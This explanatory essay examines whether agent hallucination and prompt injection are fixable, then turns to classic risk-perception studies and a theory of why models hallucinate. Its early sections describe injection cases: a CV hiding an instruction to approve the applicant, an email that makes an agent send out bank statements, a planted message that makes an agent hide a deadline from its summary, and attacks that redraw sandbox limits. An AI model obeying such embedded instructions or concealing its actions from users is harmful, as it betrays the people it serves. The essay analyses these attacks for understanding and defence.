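# Why heavy users of AI tools disagree about whether agent failures are fixable

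## What heavy users disagree about and what "fixable" can mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. People who work with agents every day disagree about whether two of the best-known agent failures are fixable. One is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The other is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was supposed to treat as data, such as a web page or an email. Knowledge of the tools doesn't explain the disagreement, since people who know them very well hold both views.

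In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The old default stopped to ask the user before most actions, while the new one, auto mode, leaves most of those decisions to an automatic classifier. In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team had told an audience that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack", in a conversation that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The interviewer was Simon Willison, the open-source developer who named prompt injection in 2022 and who, like Wu, knows Claude Code well. On 27 August, after a security researcher had broken auto mode, Willison (2026) endorsed the researcher's conclusion that if an adversary might take an interest, an agent is safe only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can reach very little.

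### An accident and an attack

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, performs multi-step tasks and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Having so little oversight makes mistakes more serious, because an agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

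Models can hallucinate without anyone trying to trick them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists documented cases, including legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and an invented reduced fare for bereaved passengers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) offers a smaller example. When asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, none of three popular models gave the correct title or year. According to the paper, these errors arise in training because the objectives that developers optimize would lead a model to make errors even if its training text contained none.

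Prompt injection works differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter would easily recognise that line as part of the CV, but the model receives the instruction and the CV as a single run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the recruiter's words and the candidate's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". An attacker can gain more than a job interview when the model is an agent. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight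 email, and one message tricks it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

A track record is a less reliable guide to future failures when an adversary is involved. If a model misstates one fact in 200 on some kind of work this month, and neither the model nor the work changes, one in 200 is a sensible guess for next month. We can't make the same inference about prompt injection, because the attacker chooses the input, keeps what works and discards what doesn't. A year without a successful attack may mean that the agent resists attacks or that nobody tried.

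An agent can wipe a production database by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. Willison (2026), writing on 8 August, treats these as two separate safety problems and worries more about attackers. Such a mistake need not involve a false statement, but like a hallucination, it can happen without an attacker.

### Three meanings of "fixable"

In its weakest sense, "fixable" means that a failure can become rare enough in ordinary use. That claim is incomplete without an acceptable failure rate. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, but that no combination of methods delivers the reliability that critical domains require. These findings are compatible because a hospital and a hobbyist can reasonably disagree about whether the same error rate is low enough.

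A much stricter meaning of "fixable" is that even a determined attacker never succeeds. A single success refutes that claim, and the public evidence suggests the outlook is poor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. The share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Newer models have done better in some tests than these models from the 2025 generation, but the pessimists' argument is about architecture. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing user input through a channel that the database engine never executes, but language models have no equivalent channel. The security researcher Ariel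 Fogel made a similar argument at a trade conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

One organisation can hold both positions at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI finds deterministic guarantees against injection "challenging" and is nonetheless optimistic about cutting the real-world risk over time. The first half of that concerns the determined attacker and the second half concerns ordinary use. (Hallucination has no attacker, so the nearest equivalent of the strict meaning is a guarantee that the model never states a falsehood on any input whatever. Few people ask that of a colleague.)

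The remaining meaning of "fixable" is containment, which limits what an agent can reach or do so that a model failure causes little harm. It doesn't make the model itself less vulnerable to manipulation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version for Claude Code in which the agent can modify files only inside its working directory and can reach the internet only through a proxy that restricts which domains it may contact. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* also recommends building systems that limit the impact of attacks that succeed.

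Containment can also fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel described attacks in which the agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, and others in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. A claim that an agent is harmless because it is contained therefore applies only to the particular sandbox it runs in. Containment also does less for hallucination, since a sandbox that keeps files from leaking can't keep a reader from believing a false sentence. A check outside the model helps with that, such as a software test that fails or a clerk who looks up the precedent.

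Suppose a city library lets an agent answer its public mailbox, which receives 40,000 messages a year. One message in a thousand, or 40 a year, contains instructions that someone has spread widely in the hope that some agent will read them. If 0.5% of these attacks succeed, the lowest rate in the competition, the library should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. That is surely rare enough for a library, so the problem is fixable in the first sense.

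Now suppose that one person sets out to hijack this agent in particular and sends it 1,000 different attempts. If each has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993

which is more than 99%. In the second sense the answer is no. (Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than this, and one who keeps rewording the same bad idea will do worse.) A better model helps less than one might hope. Cut the success rate tenfold, to 0.05%, and the accidental hijack comes once in fifty years instead of once in five. The determined attacker still has a 39% chance with 1,000 attempts, and is back above 99% with 10,000. For this person the improvement is a price rise.

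The library's agent can read only the incoming message, the public catalogue and the opening hours, and it can reply only to the address that sent the message. An attacker who hijacks it therefore gets nothing more than an odd email, so the answer in the third sense, which concerns harm, is yes. The design follows a rule that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. If the library later gives the agent access to borrowers' records so that it can answer questions about fines, the third answer changes to no, even though the model and its attack success rate are the same.

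Hallucination in the same mailbox has to be assessed separately. If one reply in 200 gives a wrong opening time, 200 people a year are misinformed, and some of them will arrive when the place is closed. Limits on the agent's reach don't prevent this. Whether 200 such errors a year are acceptable depends a good deal on how often the staff used to make them.

### What each kind of heavy user sees

"Heavy user" covers anyone who works with AI tools daily, which puts people with very different views of the same agent under one label.

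If a developer uses a coding agent all day for a year and notices few problems, that is decent evidence about hallucination but rather weak evidence about injection. Hallucinations tend to surface in ordinary sessions, because code that calls a non-existent function does not run, while injections tend to go unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around this point. An attack generally had to achieve the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply, which is usually all the user reads. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent email, and a planted message makes it mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A log of the agent's actions would reveal this, but such logs are long and few people could usefully inspect them.

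Attackers have the opposite experience. The 464 participants in the competition made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) worked. That is an average of 19 successes per participant, though a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. Someone who has broken an agent 19 times has seen failures that most developers never will. However, the conditions favored the attackers, who could read the whole conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a one-shot attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

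Builders, the people who put an agent into a product, know and can change what it has permission to do, so the containment question is largely theirs to answer. What else they see depends on what they record. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may show up. A builder without such logs is not much better placed than the developer to see either failed or successful attacks.

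Employees of the laboratories have more and broader evidence than anyone else. Wu cited thousands of tests, attacks on auto mode by outside specialists the company had commissioned, and internal use by almost everyone at Anthropic since January. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds an analysis of real customer sessions, which no outsider could have carried out, and a commissioned evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. But Anthropic chose which evidence to publish, and it sells the product.

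Some people belong to more than one group, and we can't reliably infer their opinions from their habits. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, told Wu that he still mostly ran Claude Code with its permission checks off and felt "incredibly guilty" about it.

### Where the disagreement could come from

The two sides may be answering different questions. Wu compared auto mode with the average human reviewer and said that it does not catch everything. Anthropic likewise states that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison's verdict was conditional on the attention of an adversary. On this reading, Wu was mostly talking about failure rates and Willison about determined attackers, and making that explicit would resolve much of their disagreement.

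Some of the disagreement remains even when people are answering the same question. For example, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote in August that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Saying it has been defeated is a much stronger claim than reporting a low failure rate. Willison replied that he wanted to believe it but would like more independent confirmation.

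Some of the remaining disagreement could come from people having seen different evidence. If so, their views should converge when they see each other's data. For example, the developer might read a few hundred successful attacks, or the attacker might look at ordinary traffic.

The third possible explanation is that people perceive the same evidence differently. This hypothesis comes from research on risk perception, which has linked people's judgments of how likely and serious a hazard is to their familiarity with it, their sense of control over it and how much they like or dislike it. Unlike the other two explanations, it predicts that two people who have agreed on the question and read the same data will still differ, in the direction that their familiarity, sense of control or liking would suggest. It has to apply to pessimists as well as optimists, since a career spent breaking software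 might make an attacker too gloomy, just as a thousand uneventful sessions might make a developer too relaxed.

Even where the hypothesis holds, it explains why someone has a belief but doesn't show whether the belief is true. A librarian might distrust the mailbox agent purely because a chatbot once botched a holiday booking. That is a bad reason, but the attacker with 1,000 attempts still gets through more than 99% of the time.

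## How experts and laypeople judge technological risks: the classic studies

The claim that familiarity, control and liking shape people's sense of danger goes back to the 1970s, when people were arguing about nuclear power and pesticides. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to estimate how much risk a society accepts. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, asked people instead. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and some of the members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and power mowers to handguns and nuclear power.

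### Dread and the unknown

Some participants first ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying, and others ranked them by the benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky or beneficial as the lowest. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and rated the item on nine seven-point scales. On one scale, they rated perceived control, meaning how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". On another, they rated whether the risks were new, or old and familiar. The other scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well they understand it, whether it kills many at once and how much they dread it.

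The nine ratings overlapped. Hazards rated as new, for instance, also tended to be rated as poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, describes such overlaps with a few underlying dimensions. Two were enough here, and psychologists usually call them unknown risk and dread risk. A scale's loading, a number between −1 and 1, expresses how closely it goes with a dimension. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, and *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) reports the loadings for both years. Five of the nine scales are enough to show the pattern.

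| A high score on the scale means | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed people don't know the risk | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| A mishap is likely to kill | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Familiarity was associated with the unknown dimension in both 1978 and 2013, and older hazards scored lower on it. Control was associated with the unknown dimension in 1978 but with dread in 2013, as in Slovic's studies of the 1980s. Fox-Glassman and Weber think both samples are too small for more than a qualitative comparison. Still, familiarity and control are clearly different, and a developer who has spent a year with an agent that rarely stops to ask can have plenty of familiarity but little control.

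In the founding data from 1978, judged risk correlated with dread (0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one) and with how deadly people thought a mishap would be. It had almost no correlation with newness (0.05) or controllability (−0.04). People often sum up this research by saying that new and uncontrollable hazards seem riskier, but these results don't support that, at least for judged risk.

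Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales together to predict judged risk in the 2013 data. A one-point move toward "new" added about 14 points, as the usual summary would lead us to expect. More surprisingly, a one-point move toward "controllable" also added about 15. Handguns, smoking and motor vehicles were among the riskiest items on the list, and participants thought all three fairly controllable. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from nine overlapping scales and only 30 items. Still, this result doesn't support the claim that a feeling of control makes people complacent.

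The same participants distinguished between how risky something is and whether anyone ought to do something about it. Handguns had the highest judged risk in 2013, at 77, yet participants on average considered that level about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but participants wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. The two judgments were much more closely related in 1978. A heavy user who calls an agent "fine" may likewise mean that failures are rare, or that they are common but worth tolerating, and data on failure rates can correct only the first judgment.

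### What experts mean by "risk"

*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by members of the same team, compared the League members with college students, members of a service club called the Active Club, and a group of experts. The lay groups all thought motorcycles and handguns highly risky, and vaccinations and home appliances relatively safe, but they disagreed about nuclear power, which League members and students ranked as the riskiest of the 30 items and the Active Club ranked eighth. The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than any of the lay groups did, but they were more worried than laypeople about surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power.

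For 25 of the items, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean annual fatalities. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But the researchers could predict the ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from how much they dreaded a hazard, how deadly they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings had no relationship with any of the nine characteristics.

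How people think about a disastrous year explains much of the gap between experts and laypeople over nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than 25% expected 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. Part of the gap is a factual disagreement about how bad an accident could be. But laypeople also give a disastrous year more weight, which is a decision about what "risk" should mean, and a table of annual deaths can't prove it wrong. Cat Wu and Simon Willison's disagreement over auto mode was arguably also partly about what "risk" should mean.

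Other comparisons had similar results. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste disposal and water pollution.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 2001 and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, let alone more accurately. They argued that the early studies had weak methods, and that in the later ones experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic traits known to correlate with risk judgments. *Rating the Risks* is open to this criticism. Its expert group was about fifteen people professionally involved in risk assessment, including a lawyer, an economist and a geographer.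 They were probably familiar with mortality statistics, which is useful but doesn't make someone an expert on reactors.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. For commercial aviation or handguns, the researchers could use counts of known victims. For nuclear power, they had to rely on experts' uncertain calculations about processes that nobody fully understood, so it is not very surprising that experts agreed with the estimates. The problem is worse for prompt injection, because victims who never notice an attack can't report it.

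### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

The more useful people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this pattern in two ways, found it robust, and linked it to a person's overall evaluation of the technology. People who liked a technology judged its risks low and its benefits high, while those who disliked it did the opposite.

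People tend to judge activities they see as more beneficial to be less risky. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that very beneficial things may be dangerous or safe, while things that are dangerous and useless tend to get banned. Among the activities that remain, risk and benefit should if anything rise together. They explain the inverse pattern by the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from an overall good or bad feeling about the thing instead of assessing each separately.

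Calculation, rather than feeling, might explain the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. When asked about risk, people may subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by putting people under time pressure. People in a hurry have less capacity for calculation and should rely more on feeling, so the inverse link should get stronger if they are using the affect heuristic.

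In one study, researchers had 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. For 28 of the students, the computer started beeping after 5.2 seconds on each item and continued until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. Within each student's ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The time limit seemed to matter more when the researchers calculated the correlation across students for each item, which averaged −0.37 with the limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it.

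The result is suggestive, but the experiment was small and the time pressure rather mild. The hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating, and the others spent about 5.5. For four of the 23 items, including mobile phones, the inverse link was slightly weaker under pressure.

A second experiment changed people's feelings more directly. Participants read about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology, such as nuclear power, and their judgments of the other shifted too. For example, people who read that the benefits were high judged the risk to be lower. They could also have reached that judgment by calculation, because a bigger benefit leaves a smaller net risk. The evidence that feelings drive these judgments therefore depends on taking the two experiments together.

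The inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit doesn't appear in every study. Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 League study as an example of it, but Fox-Glassman and Weber report no significant relationship, either in that study or in their own. One difference is that separate groups judged risk and benefit in 2013, whereas each of the Australian students judged both.

### Averages are not people

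The Australian data also illustrate a mistake that is easy to make with this literature, which is to treat a correlation across items as if it described differences between people. For the students who had no clock, averaging the ratings for each item and then correlating risk with benefit across the 23 items gives −0.75. Comparing the same students' ratings with each other, one item at a time, gives the −0.12 above. Squaring these correlations shows that one rating accounts for 56% of the variation in the other in the first calculation and about 1% in the second.

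The averages look much tidier because averaging removes the differences between people. Averages are enough to study why the public fears reactors more than bicycles, but they can't explain why two colleagues disagree about one coding agent, because that depends on how the colleagues differ. They are like two students who disagree about alcohol or cars, so the relevant figure is nearer to −0.12, or −0.37 if they are in a rush.

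The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pressed this objection for years. He estimated that dread, novelty and the rest explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's risk judgments. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, the nine scales explain 82% of the variation in the *average* judged risk of the 30 items, but they warn that averages lose detail and probably make people look more consistent than they are. Their participants agreed little about which hazards were controllable or new, scoring 0.24 for control and 0.26 for newness on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

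Familiarity with a tool, or liking it, may still affect how an individual judges its safety, but the effect is likely to be modest. One person's enthusiasm for a tool is also poor evidence that enthusiasm produced their opinion of its safety.

### Control and unrealistic optimism

The best evidence that perceived control lowers people's sense of danger comes from separate research on how people compare themselves with others. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students whether various events were more or less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. They can't all be right, and Weinstein called the pattern unrealistic optimism. The size of the bias depended partly on how controllable the event seemed.

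Weinstein suspected that people think of their own precautions and forget that others take precautions too. To test this, he had one group of students list what would affect their own chances of certain events, then had a second group read the lists. The second group became less optimistic about those events, although the bias didn't disappear. Klein and Helweg-Larsen pooled the later studies in 2002 and confirmed that people who feel more in control of a hazard tend to show more of this bias. The strength of the link depended on who took part and how the researchers measured optimism.

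This finding doesn't show that a particular developer who says "that wouldn't happen with my setup" is wrong, for two reasons. First, a questionnaire can show that a group is too optimistic as a whole without showing which of its members are wrong. If two careless members of a 20-person team cause every accident, the other 18 are all correct in thinking themselves safer than the team's average. Second, developers sometimes do have control over an agent. A developer who has removed the agent's access to the production database has made it harder for the agent to wipe that database.

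The other reason is that unrealistic optimism is about how people rate their own risk relative to others'. A person can believe that they run less risk than their colleagues and still overestimate the danger to everyone, themselves included. So a pessimist can show this bias by believing that agents are dangerous in general but making an exception for their own.

### When the experts disagree with each other

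The closest precedent for a dispute among heavy users is disagreement within a profession, which Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) studied in *Intuitive Toxicology*. They spent almost a year testing survey questions about chemical risks, then collected answers from 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Neil (Kraus under another surname), Malmfors and Slovic summarise the survey in a shorter paper with the same title.

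As expected, the survey found that toxicologists paid attention to the dose, while the public tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous. But the toxicologists also disagreed sharply with one another on the basic question of whether animal tests can predict what a chemical will do to people. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did, a difference that Neil and colleagues call an "affiliation bias".

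Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated the survey with Canadian and British toxicologists. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports 150 Canadian replies, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports 312 British ones. All three surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical causes cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed.

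| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Toxicologists in industry were the most sceptical in every country when an animal test produced a result that was bad for a chemical. Yet they trusted animal tests in general about as much as the other groups did, or more. In Canada, between 68% and 72% of each of the three groups agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In the United States and Britain, industry toxicologists had more confidence in animal tests than their university colleagues did.

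This gap may reflect self-interest, but it shrank from about 30 percentage points in the American survey to 10 or less in the British one, and the groups differed in more than their employers. Slovic and colleagues note that Canadian toxicologists in industry had done more product testing and had more experience of work with humans, while those in universities did more laboratory research. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the university group and 22.9% of the industry group, and women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did. People who are less worried about chemicals may also be more willing to work for a company that makes them. In both countries, the researchers concluded that further studies were needed to separate these causes.

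The surveys also can't show who was right. Of all the British toxicologists surveyed, 85.5% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some of the effects occur only at high doses. So the industry group held a stronger version of a view that most of the profession shared.

In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) put similar questions to 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company, who judged the risks to be even lower than the British toxicologists had. The sample was small and came from one firm, but the result fits the pattern.

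The Canadian survey tested more directly whether experts read the same evidence differently. Every toxicologist received the same table of results from a two-year study of bromoethane, labelled "Chemical B", in male and female rats and mice. They rated the strength of the evidence of cancer in each of the four groups of animals. Only eight people (5.7%) matched the verdicts of the official US panel on all four. Slovic and colleagues later gave the same exercise to the British toxicologists, and again only eight matched, 2.6% of a larger sample.

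Some of this variation had little to do with toxicology. Canadian toxicologists were more likely to see evidence of cancer in the animal table if they thought nuclear power stations posed a high risk to society, if they were women, or if they didn't think that people in authority tend to abuse their power. Together with respondents' views of a second chemical, these traits accounted for about 16% of the differences in how people read the table. Worry also seems to be partly a general habit. The survey asked about 38 hazards, and for 96% of the pairs, people who rated one hazard as riskier tended to rate the other as riskier too. Even ratings of nuclear power and street drugs had a correlation of 0.32.

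These results are the strongest support in the classic studies for the idea that two experts with the same data can differ because of who they are. But if only 16% of the differences are associated with such traits, a good part of the remaining 84% must come from the evidence itself, which the researchers chose because its interpretation wasn't obvious.

### Predictions about heavy users of AI

Each of these mechanisms implies something about heavy users that could turn out to be false.

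The first prediction, based on familiarity, is that as uneventful months go by, a developer's estimate of the risk of prompt injection will fall about as much as their estimate of the risk of hallucination. Evidence alone would not produce equal declines, because ordinary work exposes hallucinations much better than injections. Security researchers are more familiar with injection than anyone, so their own precautions should also loosen as they use agents, even if their public warnings stay the same. If they instead become more careful the longer they use agents, what they have seen matters more than familiarity.

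Prediction 2 is based on perceived control. Users will think their own agent is safer than a colleague's agent with identical permissions, especially when they approve its actions or write its instructions themselves. People responsible for agents that others operate, such as a company's security staff, will think the same setup is riskier than its operators do. Accident records for matching setups would show which group is closer to the truth.

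Prediction 3 comes from the affect heuristic. Among people who have read the same security evidence, those who like a tool more will judge it less risky. A better test is to give them news only about the tool's usefulness. A release that makes an agent faster, with no change to its security, should lower its fans' estimate of the injection risk. Conversely, news of a successful attack should make critics think the agent is less useful. The results from the Australian students suggest that the effect will be weak when people take their time.

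Prediction 4 comes from the expert-lay gap. Much of the difference between heavy users' and the public's answers will disappear if everyone has to estimate the same quantity, such as the number of hijacked sessions per 100,000 over the next year. The difference should widen again if they are asked about a disastrous year. If it stays the same regardless of the wording, the two groups disagree about the facts, not about what "risk" means.

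Prediction 5, based on the research on toxicologists, is that staff at AI labs and outside researchers will mostly agree on whether a security test is sound as long as they don't know the result. Once they know it, staff will find more faults in a test their product failed, and outsiders will find more faults in one it passed. Outsiders have interests too, since a researcher known for breaking agents or a company that sells protection against prompt injection has something to lose if the problem is solved.

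## Hallucination: will language models stop making things up?

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". That August the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable."

Suleyman treated hallucination as an engineering problem that shrinks as models improve. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen agreed in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (2025) and credited larger models with much of the decline. Bender blamed a mismatch between the technology and the uses people propose for it. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports a related view among some researchers, that models which work by predicting the next word will never be completely free of hallucination. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), Dan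 Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, calls language models "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues offered another explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025. They argue that models still present guesses as fact because the tests on which developers compete reward it. This is compatible with much of what the others say. A system that produces plausible text can become very accurate, and an engineering problem can persist because developers are optimising for the wrong score.

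### Scoring the early forecasts

Suleyman's forecast is unusually easy to check because other people tried to bet against it. Gordon Crovitz recounts the exchange in *AI gets accurate*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already offered $25,000. Marcus later reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. This gives the forecast a numerical threshold, although the figure comes from Suleyman's opponent.

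By that number, the forecast did well on everyday material. AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1 had done slightly worse than GPT-5, so the decline was uneven. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* covers a different test, in which models summarise a document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2.6% of its summaries and xAI's Grok 4 in 4.8%.

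All of these rates are far below 20%, but someone who asked GPT-5.2 twenty such questions a day would still get a response with a major error about once a day. Few people would call that "largely eliminated". Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, at one point put the chance at 8%. Suleyman was right only on the terms Marcus reported, which were looser than most readers would have assumed.

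Forecasts with shorter deadlines are harder to defend. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman said in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months, and that Hoffman then declined a $100,000 bet. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) reported that prediction from a former Google researcher. Crovitz expected models to begin to stop making things up during 2024, because Crovitz thought companies and governments would pay only for trustworthy answers. Crovitz's company, NewsGuard, sells reliability ratings of news sources to AI developers, so Crovitz was also predicting demand for its product.

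Researchers were more pessimistic than the executives. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 researchers to report on the state of the field. Another 475 people responded to the panel's survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) found that around 60% disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The panel wrote that "Factuality is far from solved", and noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had correctly answered less than half of SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult questions.

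That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that declines to answer also fails to answer correctly. The survey question also failed to define "solved", and 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness, as researchers currently formulate it, is ill-defined. Some respondents suggested that the field stop talking about solving these problems and work on reducing the risk.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

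Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to answer questions helpfully. Kalai and colleagues give a different explanation of hallucination for each stage.

The analysis of pretraining generously assumes that every statement in the training text is true. A model could then avoid all errors by reciting that text, or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but neither model would have learned the language. The interesting case is a model that learns the language well and produces new sentences.

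Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible false ones picked at random. A base model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, we count the model as accepting any statement whose probability is above 1/|E|. The theorem is

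error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Calibration here means that the statements above the cut-off make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. It is the same idea as a weather forecaster whose "70% chance of rain" days turn out wet 70% of the time.

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the quiz. The first is accepting false statements. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all the false statements must generate those statements at least 10% of the time. The second is rejecting true statements. Suppose 10% of real text falls below the cut-off. A calibrated model then also generates statements from below the cut-off 10% of the time. Nearly all of these are false, because true statements are few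 and each one below the cut-off has only a tiny probability. Together, the two sources of error make up about 20% of what the model generates. The error rate on the quiz is only half that, 10%, because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz. This difference is the factor of 2.

With birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because if a model could improve its predictions by scaling up the probability of everything above the cut-off, further training would usually do that. So when a base model can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will also generate false ones.

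A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when the birthday actually falls.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, in a paper about sampling species. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, corrections in the full theorem lower this minimum by about one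 percentage point, to 19%, and bad calibration can lower it further.

The number of facts that appear only once matters because it is an estimate of how much of the same kind never appeared at all. This does not imply that models forget whatever they see only once, and a model might remember every one of those birthdays.

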